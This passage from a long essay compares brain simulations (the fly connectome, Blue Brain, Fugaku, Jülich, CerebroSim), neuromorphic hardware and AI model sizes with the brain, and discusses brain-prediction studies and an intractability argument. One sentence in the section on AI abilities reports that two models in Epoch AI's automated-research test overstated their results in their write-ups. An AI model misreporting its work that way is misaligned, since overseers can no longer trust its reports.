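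Shiu's model, and so Eon's fly, lacks plasticity, meaning that its connections never change. Andregg acknowledges that the fly cannot form long-term memories as a result, though it might manage very short ones. Real flies keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the animal turns, and Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model with fixed connections has reproduced this. But a memory held in ongoing activity is lost when the activity stops, and a lasting one needs a physical change in the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale from a completely static network to one whose connections grow and disappear, and Shiu's model is at the static end.

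Adding rules for plasticity would let a copy learn new things, but would not give it the original animal's memories, which depend on how experience changed that animal's synapses and cells. Shiu's model gives every synapse the same strength, so if learning had strengthened a synapse without adding new ones, the model would miss the change. The simulated fly also combines data from several animals, so it does not represent the experience of any one fly. To show that they had copied a memory, researchers would have to teach an animal something, map its brain afterwards and show that the model responds as the trained animal did, while a model of an untrained animal does not. No one has done this test with any of these worm, fly or zebrafish models.

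## Large simulations: what running a brain-sized network shows

The models of the worm and the fly start from a complete wiring diagram. Nobody has such a diagram for a mammal's brain, so researchers who simulate one have to generate most of its wiring from partial data. They have still built very large models, including two with as many neurons as the human brain.

Running a brain-sized network shows that a computer can store and update one. Whether it also shows that the network works like a brain depends on how the model represents each neuron, where the wiring came from, and what the builders compared the results with.

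| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex, Blue Brain | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | 3,400 | Branched, active dendrites | Shapes of sampled cells |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | About 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Branched, passive dendrites | Maps of links between regions |
| Macaque visual areas, Jülich | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 5,900 | Point neuron | Anatomical data on each area |
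| Random network, Jülich | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 | Point neuron | Random |
| Human brain, Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Point neuron | MRI scans |
| Human brain, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | Point neuron | MRI scans |

The two models with the most neurons have the fewest synapses per neuron. AI Impacts estimates that the human brain averages at least 2,000 synapses per neuron.

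### The Blue Brain rat cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who later launched the Human Brain Project, started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. The project spent almost two decades trying to rebuild a rodent's brain in software. Its largest model of rat cortex covers part of the region that processes touch. Each simulated neuron has the shape of a real cell and is divided into many small compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so the dendrites can produce their own spikes.

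The researchers had measured only a tiny sample of the connections, so they predicted the rest from the cells' shapes. Markram and colleagues described the method in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), using an early version of the model with 31,000 neurons. They packed the cells into a virtual block of tissue, and a program found the places where one cell's axon passed close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. Real neurons form synapses at only some of these places, so the program discarded candidates until the numbers matched the available measurements. Where data on young rats were missing, they used measurements from rats of other ages and from other animals.

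Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that very detailed models often run thousands of times slower than real time. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) uses ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of the rat's touch cortex as an example of how much computation such models need.

The Blue Brain team tested its model more thoroughly than the builders of larger simulations have tested theirs. Most long-range input to a piece of cortex comes from outside it, so the team supplied artificial input and adjusted it until the neurons in each layer fired at chosen rates. The team then repeated several laboratory experiments without changing the settings for each one. The model reproduced the timing of responses to a brief touch to within milliseconds, and some effects of activating chosen cells with light. These results support it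 as a model of how a typical patch of rat cortex responds over a fraction of a second. The background firing rates are not evidence for the model, because the team had set them.

### A mouse's cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, as in the Blue Brain model, but the dendrites are simpler. The simulation program, Neulite, uses the "perisomatic" neuron model, according to its developers. This model has active ion channels at the cell body and treats the dendrites as passive cables. It reproduces how a signal weakens on its way to the cell body, but not the spikes that real dendrites can produce.

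The Allen Institute supplied the data. One of its databases describes the shapes and electrical properties of individual neurons. Another shows which regions send axons to which others, based on experiments in which researchers injected a tracer into living mice. The tracer data give the strength of the links between regions but not which neurons connect to each other, so the team had to generate the 26 billion individual synapses.

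Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, which is fast for a model this detailed. Feng, Lyu and colleagues, who later built the CerebroSim model in the table, cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the Fugaku run. Over 32 seconds, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ per neuron per simulated second. Simulating 86 billion such neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is two million times Carlsmith's best guess for performing the brain's tasks, and about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for emulation at this level of detail.

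Arkhipov told GeekWire that the run showed the simulation was technically feasible, but that building a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model complete or accurate. This model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only rough sensory input. He said that better models would need far more data than anyone has.

He also expects that a model of a macaque monkey's brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. That is about 670 times as many neurons as in the mouse cortex. If running time grew in proportion, simulating one second of the monkey's brain activity would take about six hours.

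### What the Jülich group ran and what it projected

A group at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, uses much simpler neurons to simulate larger networks. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to set up networks of point neurons on GPUs, the chips that also train most AI systems. The work prepares the group's software for JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, but the tests ran on other machines.

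The first test used a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, each represented by a one-square-millimetre patch with a realistic density of neurons and synapses. The new method cut the time to build the network from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation then ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. The neurons' firing patterns agreed statistically with those from an earlier version of the program. This shows that the new software runs the model correctly, but it is not a new test of the model against a monkey's brain.

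The second test measured how large a network the software could handle. The network had one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and each neuron received 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons. The largest run used 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Each GPU held 225,000 neurons, for a total of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so the researchers had each of four GPUs build the part of a much larger network that it would hold if thousands of GPUs shared the work. They measured the memory and set-up time this took, without simulating any neurons firing. From these results they projected that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

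The projection is reasonable for memory. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER has 23,536 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, while Leonardo's GPUs have 64 gigabytes each. At the same number of synapses per gigabyte as in the largest run, JUPITER would hold about 90 trillion synapses. Speed is much less certain, because the main bottleneck in large networks of point neurons is sending spikes between chips, and the estimates were made without testing this.

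Even the full network might have far fewer connections than a human cortex. Golosio and colleagues describe 35 trillion connections as about 10% of those in the human cortex, and by that count 100 trillion would be less than a third.

Some press coverage reported the projection as something the team had already achieved. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that the team had demonstrated a network on JUPITER that matched the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The network the team ran had about 1% of those neurons and 3% of those connections. It was also smaller than some much older simulations. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists one on Japan's K computer with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

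The Jülich group does not appear to have run the full network since. In 2026 NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* described four projects that had used JUPITER. The one about the brain, CytoNet, is an AI model trained on images of tissue from 21 donated brains and does not simulate spiking neurons.

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, argues that network size matters because large networks can do things that small ones cannot. The random network illustrates one possible reason. The smallest version has 11,250 neurons, each with 11,250 inputs, so any two neurons receive many of their signals from the same cells and tend to fire together. In the version with 230 million neurons, two neurons share only about half an input on average. Shrinking a network while keeping a realistic number of synapses per neuron can therefore distort its activity. This is a good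 reason to run large models, but it does not show that a large random network does anything a brain does.

### Two simulations with 86 billion neurons

Other groups have already simulated as many neurons as the human brain has. In 2024, Lu and colleagues described the Digital Brain, which ran on 14,012 GPUs, in *Nature Computational Science*. They based it on MRI scans and adjusted it to fit recorded brain activity. Its simulated fMRI signals correlated highly with those of a resting brain. As with the personal brain models described earlier, many different patterns of firing could produce the same fMRI signal.

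*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) roughly doubled the number of synapses to 100 trillion. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that Tom's Hardware (2026) reports was still the fastest on the TOP500 list in November 2026. By neuron and synapse count, a simulation at the scale of the human brain therefore exists, although it has fewer synapses than the 2001 estimate for the neocortex alone.

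To build the model, the team divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks. They used MRI to estimate the amount of grey matter in each block of cortex, and set its number of neurons accordingly. They used a second type of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set the probability that a neuron in one block would connect to a neuron in another. Each block contained a standard circuit of point neurons, and the program drew individual synapses at random according to the connection probabilities.

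Storing 100 trillion synapses would have taken too much memory, so the program uses a random number generator to recreate a neuron's synapses whenever it fires. The generator starts from the same number each time, so it produces the same synapses. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of what it had been. Izhikevich's early simulation also recreated synapses this way.

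This method works only if the synapses stay the same. If the model learned, every synapse that changed would need its own stored value, and most of the memory saving would disappear. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity for a different reason. Biologists do not know enough about it to set its values across a whole brain. Adding it would require both more data and a different way to store the network.

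The team measured the program's speed in FLOP/s and did not compare it with real time. The published evidence that the model resembles a brain is thin. It consists of plots of when 5,638 of the 86 billion neurons fired in two versions of the model, one representing a healthy brain and the other a brain with epilepsy. The researchers describe the firing as more clustered and irregular in the epileptic version. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals, which they expect better models of blood flow to reduce.

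### Wiring drawn from statistics

In all of these models, the wiring is right only on average. For example, the program might connect one type of cell to another 10% of the time, picking the particular pairs at random. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told New Scientist, as quoted by Tangermann, that researchers may be able to build simulations the size of a brain but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

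A model of the fruit fly brain provides direct evidence that the particular connections matter. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the model's connection strengths, it almost always stopped responding to sugar. Nobody has been able to run this test on a mammal's whole cortex, because it requires knowing the real wiring.

Modellers reply that they can improve the statistical rules as more maps appear. The Blue Brain team built a second version of its network using rules from electron microscope images, which show that some inhibitory cells are much more likely to connect to certain targets. Modellers also reply that many questions do not depend on one animal's exact connections. For example, the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) suggests using the mouse model to study how seizures spread, which may be much the same in brains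 that differ in detail.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps with emulation of a particular person's brain, since better rules only produce a more typical one.

### Different settings that give the same activity

Even with a perfect wiring diagram, modellers would face the problem that held back the worm models: many combinations of connection strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity. For example, a neuron that receives 10 units of excitation and 6 of inhibition has a net input of 4, and so does a neuron that receives 20 and 16, so a recording of average firing rate might not distinguish them. If a drug halves the inhibition, the first neuron's net input rises to 7 and the second's to 12. A model with the wrong values can therefore fit every recording of normal activity and still fail in a new situation.

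In the classic demonstration, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated a circuit of three cell types that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. They varied the cells and synapses to make about 20 million versions, and more than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm. Some of these had very different settings but almost indistinguishable activity. The human brain has billions of times as many neurons as this model, and a simulation of it would have far more values to set.

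The same problem affects models that combine measurements from many animals. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch and colleagues (2002) found many settings that made a model neuron fire one spike per burst. When they averaged these settings, the neuron fired three spikes per burst. A model built from average measurements might therefore behave unlike any of the animals measured.

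Modellers accept that the problem exists. One response is that it partly reflects biology, because real animals also reach the same behaviour with different settings, so a model does not need to find a single correct set. This is a good defence for a model of a typical brain, but not for an emulation of one brain, which has to respond to new situations as that brain would.

Another response is to test a model against several kinds of data at once. Pronold and colleagues built a spiking model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with wiring between areas based on diffusion scans. The model matched aspects of both single-neuron firing and fMRI signals only when the connections between areas were strong enough. This ruled out some possible settings, but many remain. Switching chosen neurons on or off, as Zanichelli and colleagues recommend for small animals, would distinguish the two neurons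 in the example above, but researchers cannot do this systematically in people.

### Energy use

Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts when running the standard supercomputer benchmark, while the human brain uses 20 watts. At 30 megawatts, Fugaku would use about a billion joules in the 32 seconds it needs to simulate one second of activity in a mouse's cortex. A human brain takes a year and a half to use that much energy, and it has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the model. The simulation may have drawn less power than the benchmark, but even at a tenth of the power it would have used far more energy than a brain does.

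Newer machines are more efficient, but the improvement is small compared with the gap between them and the brain. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* describes JUPITER as the most energy-efficient machine in its class. JUPITER still draws about 16 megawatts on the benchmark, as much as 800,000 human brains.

Part of the gap comes from using the wrong kind of computer. At the speeds Feng and colleagues report, the Fugaku run used less than 2% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed, and CerebroSim used about 1% of the peak speed of its nodes. The main reasons are the memory and communication limits described earlier. For example, CerebroSim's spike messages averaged 357 bytes, while the network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes.

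### Neuromorphic computers

Neuromorphic computers are built from artificial spiking neurons. Like the brain, they store each synapse's strength close to where it is used, and they save energy by doing most of their work only when a spike arrives.

By a rough estimate, Intel's first Loihi chip used about 100 times as much energy per synaptic event as the brain. The middle values of Carlsmith's estimate imply that about 9 × 10¹³ spikes reach the brain's synapses each second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this number gives about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event, including everything else the brain does with its energy. Intel's 2018 figure for Loihi was about 24 picojoules, which covers only the synaptic operation itself.

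The largest neuromorphic machines have more than a billion neurons. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts.

As with the large simulations, the neuron counts make these machines look closer to a brain than they are. Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron, while a neuron in the human cortex has about 10,000. Matching the number of synapses in the human neocortex would take about 1,600 such machines, which would draw more than 3 megawatts. That would be a fraction of the power the supercomputers use, but about 160,000 times what a brain uses.

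Specialised hardware can also simulate a small piece of cortex faster than real time. A common test is a model of the circuit beneath about one square millimetre of cortex, with roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system, neuroAIx, that ran this model 20 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating a year of activity would take about 18 days. At the speed of the Fugaku run, it would take 32 years, so the Fugaku model would be too slow for studying learning that takes months, even if its synapses could change.

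## AI systems in use compared with the brain

The largest brain simulations have as many neurons as a person but do nothing useful. AI systems in everyday use have a small fraction of the brain's connections, yet they write software, translate and prove theorems. This makes them a good test of the usual comparison between a parameter and a synapse. If the number of connections determined what a network can do, these systems should be far behind people at almost everything.

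### Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found that language models grew about ten-million-fold between 1950 and 2018, then another hundred-thousand-fold in the next four years. The table compares some published model sizes with the estimated 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Share of the neocortex's synapses |
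|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 110 million | 0.00007% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 0.0009% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer | 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.7% |

Based on the first four rows, it was reasonable in 2021 to expect a network the size of a brain within a few years. NVIDIA (2021) forecast in a keynote slide that models would reach 100 trillion parameters by 2023. This assumed slower growth than the recent trend. The models on the slide had grown almost 1,900-fold in a little over two years, from 94 million parameters to 175 billion, and the forecast required a further 570-fold increase in about three.

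Cerebras announced its "brain-scale" system that August. Andrew Feldman, who runs the company, told VentureBeat (2021) that it would make the largest networks 100 times bigger. In Will Knight's Wired article, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, he said his engineers had tested the system with made-up parameters because nobody had a model of that size to train. Feldman also said he had gathered from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years.

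The GPT-4 figure then spread without the qualification. In September 2021 a newsletter writer repeated it in an article that drew 100,000 readers, and later apologised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, denied the figure soon after the article appeared. Charts showing a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4 still circulated after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and two of them drew 5 million views. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving its size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4o, a later version, had about 200 billion parameters and was probably a tenth the size of the original. That puts GPT-4 at around 2 trillion parameters, a fiftieth of the rumoured size.

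In 2022, the BaGuaLu team demonstrated only the capacity to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, but much of the coverage treated the system as the one forecast that came true. The South China Morning Post reported that the team had used its supercomputer to train a model of that size. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a survey for researchers, lists BaGuaLu in the same table as finished models such as GPT, and dates it a year too early.

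*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's successor system, which trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at more than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The new system is faster than the original, but its model is 167 times smaller than the one in the 2022 demonstration, which suggests that developers want more than a high parameter count.

### Why the growth stopped

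The computation needed to train a network is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022 most developers chose the larger network. That year Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that this was a mistake. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). With about the same computation, it outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

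Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which matters a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users. According to Epoch AI, the best models began shrinking in 2023. It did not expect this to last, and published sizes have indeed reached new records in 2026. But growth since the Switch Transformer has been slow. If sizes had doubled each year after it, the largest network of 2026 would have about 51 trillion parameters. The largest with a published count and freely available weights has 2.8 trillion.

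That model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that the previous Chinese leaders had 1.6 trillion parameters and that another company, MiniMax, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion. In October Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese news report, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026), says the new version is the same network after much more post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Moonshot used the extra computation to improve the model's existing connections.

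*Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a Moonshot representative who compared a model's parameters to the neural connections in a human brain and said that more parameters can raise the upper limit of the model's abilities. By that comparison, K3 has less than 2% as many parameters as a human neocortex has connections.

### What is known about the closed models

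The strongest models come from American companies that do not publish their models' sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size and nearly everything else about its design. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep sizes secret, because a parameter count would tell customers and rivals something about their costs. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) points out that if two models perform alike, the smaller is preferable because it costs less to run.

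Elon Musk is an exception. In November 2025 he put Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters and the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion, according to Thompson's collection of model size estimates. Seven months later he announced Grok 4.5. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) gives its size as 1.5 trillion, half that of its predecessor. Even 6 trillion parameters is about a twenty-seventh of the number of synapses in the neocortex.

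Outsiders have to estimate the size of the other companies' models from their behaviour. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this with about 1,400 questions on obscure facts. A network can't work out an obscure fact by reasoning and has to store it, so the number of such facts it knows should give some indication of its size. Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of correct answers. When Li predicted each model's size from the results for the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

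The method gives about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates are much less reliable than the test suggests, because both lie well outside the range of sizes that Li could check. A model's knowledge also depends on its training data. Models that refuse to answer some questions will look smaller than they are, so Li treats his figures for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds. If the estimates are even roughly right, the largest models in use have between a thirtieth and a fifteenth as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses.

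### Which parameters to count

Even an exact count would be hard to compare with a brain, because most large models no longer use all their parameters at once. In a mixture-of-experts network, each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Zhai and colleagues' examples include Mixtral, an early one, and Kimi K2. Mixtral picks 2 of 8 experts and so uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters (28%). Kimi K2 picks 8 of 384 and uses 32.6 billion of 1.04 trillion (3%).

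Li found that the total parameter count predicted a model's factual knowledge better than the active count did, which makes sense if the experts store different facts. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic the model does for each token.

The choice of measure changes the comparison with the brain a good deal. The neocortex has about 160 times as many stored connections as Kimi K2. But a synapse is idle most of the time, and a chip can use the same parameter over and over. If a model like K2 produces 100 tokens a second for one user, it uses about 3 × 10¹² connections a second, while Carlsmith's middle values imply that about 9 × 10¹³ spikes reach synapses each second. On this measure the brain is only about 30 times ahead, and the ratio could easily be 300 or 3 because firing rates are uncertain.

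*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) bases its parameter estimate on the brain's computation instead of its synapses. It uses Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs for one second of brain activity and assumes that a network spends about 10 FLOPs per parameter on each input. Doing a second's worth of brain computation in one pass would then take 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. The estimate doubles this range because a network trained as efficiently as possible has to be about twice as large as one trained until it stops improving. This gives an upper bound of 2 trillion to 20 quadrillion parameters for matching anything a person can do in a second.

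Kimi K3 is just above the bottom of that range. But the conversion assumes that every parameter is used on every pass, and in a mixture-of-experts model most are not. If K3 uses 3% of its parameters per pass, as K2 does, one pass takes about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a second of brain activity. Passing the bound in parameters is therefore weak evidence that K3 does as much computation as a brain. The estimate is also an upper bound by design, and many abilities are expected to need far smaller models, according to its main text.

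A model can have 6% of the required connections or nearly all of them, depending on which part of the brain it is compared with, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on parameter counts. Li's figure for GPT-5.5, about 10 trillion parameters, is about 6% of the cortex's 164 trillion synapses. But the two classic language regions take up about 3 of the cortex's roughly 50 anatomical areas, and that share of the synapses is also about 10 trillion. The language regions alone are a poor comparison for a chatbot, because people need other parts of the brain even to understand a sentence, and current models also interpret images, write code and make plans, which people do with other parts of the brain.

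### What these systems can and cannot do

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central questions in the same field. OpenAI published it alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), and also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long used to argue that certain problems can't be solved much faster than with known methods. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it.

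Software verification is a similar example. Proving that a program has a given security property used to take experts years, and the proof for one small operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. These proofs are narrower than the kernel proof, but no team of people had attempted anything on this scale.

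The same generation of models does much worse at deciding what is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their scores are not evidence that they could have invented it.

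AI models also have difficulty judging other people's ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the other below it. Progress on proofs and on judging proposals may have been so uneven because a proof is either valid or not and a model can practise on millions of them, whereas nobody can check a research proposal in that way.

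People also learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who read 250 words a minute without sleeping for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Chinchilla from nearly five times that. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so it needs the extra text mainly to acquire its general abilities. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and evolution gave them a head start.

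These results do not fit well with the idea that a network needs as many connections as the brain to do the brain's work. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has under 2% as many connections as the neocortex has synapses, about three months behind the best closed models on a collection of benchmarks. Size still helps, as Li's results on factual knowledge show, but data and training have made up for much of the difference in size. The models' failures also do not seem to come from having too few connections. If they did, the larger closed models should judge research proposals much better than small models, but on *TASTE* the newest closed models did not.

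No model meets Carlsmith's standard for matching a person's function, which covers any task a brain can perform. Models have come much closer to that standard without approaching the brain's size, and their structure has hardly become more like the brain's. A language model has no spikes, no neuromodulators and no cells with branching dendrites. Developers usually fix its parameters when training ends, whereas a person's synapses keep changing during every conversation. K3 can work with a million tokens of text at once, the length of several long novels, which no person could remember word for word.

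### Whether larger networks become more brain-like inside

A network might still represent the world as a brain does, even if its parts are different. Researchers test this by predicting brain recordings from a model's internal activity. A volunteer listens to a story in a scanner that records activity at each point in the brain. The researchers feed the same story to a language model and, for each word, take the numbers inside one of its layers. For each point in the brain, they find the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the recorded signal, then check the match on a part of the story they had set aside. The score is often given as a share of the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could get, given that the same person's brain responds a little differently to the same story each time.

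In an early study, *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared how well 43 language models predicted brain responses to sentences. The best models predicted nearly all of the variation that was not due to noise, and models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain responses better. This suggested that brains and language models might be solving the same problem, prediction, in related ways.

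Larger language models predict brain activity better, but with diminishing returns. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, tested how well models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters predicted fMRI recordings from three people who had listened to many hours of stories. Each tenfold increase in size improved prediction by about the same amount, and the full 240-fold increase raised the correlation with the recordings by about 15%. In some regions, including part of the auditory cortex, the largest models were already near the noise ceiling, which leaves little room for improvement there even for a model like Kimi K3, with more than 90 times as many parameters as the largest one tested.

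For vision, gains in predicting brain activity have stopped more clearly. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks of different sizes to recognise objects. As the networks and their training sets grew, their answers and mistakes became steadily more like those of people and monkeys, but their ability to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex levelled off. Linsley and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that, among networks that recognise objects in photographs, the most accurate had become poorer models of a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the region most involved in recognising objects.

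High scores are also weaker evidence of similarity to the brain than they appear. fMRI signals change slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart are nearly the same. If researchers pick their test scans at random from the whole recording, most have a near-copy in the training data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. When they chose test scans at random, a feature based only on the scans' closeness in time outperformed the language models and accounted for most of the variation in brain activity that the models had explained. On one of the datasets, sentence length, sentence position in the passage and simple word meanings largely explained the models' scores.

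That criticism applies to particular datasets, and Antonello and colleagues used long stories, which make it easier to keep the test material separate. Another objection applies however well researchers split the data. Suppose one brain region responds more to nouns than to verbs. Any model that distinguishes nouns from verbs can predict the region's activity, even if it does so by looking words up in a dictionary. The fitting step makes this easier still, since it can pick whatever is useful from thousands of numbers and ignore the rest. In *On Logical Inferences over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) treat it as a basic error of logic to conclude that a model works as the brain does because it predicts the brain's activity. A model that worked as the brain does would predict that activity, but so could a model that works differently.

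I would give the scores more weight if they came with interventions. Researchers can switch off part of a network and check whether the predicted change matches the effect of damage to the corresponding part of a patient's brain, or of briefly disrupting that part with electrodes.

### The argument that human-like cognition cannot be learned

The evidence above concerns existing systems. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no future system, whatever its size, will achieve human-like behaviour by learning from data. They claim to prove that the task is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing power is enough.

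In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method. Her task is to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves as a person might. Each situation has a set of acceptable human behaviours, and the program only has to choose one of them noticeably more often than it would by picking at random. Her method can even fail most of the time, provided it succeeds often enough to be worth repeating.

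The proof links this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Someone receives examples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether a short program predicts every output or no short program does better than guessing. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could give it the examples and test the program it returned on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true, and if it never did, the second would be. A fast way to learn human behaviour would therefore be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this would give fast randomised solutions to every problem in the class NP, which nearly all computer scientists think is impossible.

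The time a computer needs to solve a problem depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of n bits, 100 bits take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. If it takes n³ steps, 100 bits take a million steps, which the same machine performs in a trillionth of a second. A description of an ordinary human situation contains far more than 100 bits. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will almost certainly not be anything like human minds, and that people who see human-like thought in them are mistaken.

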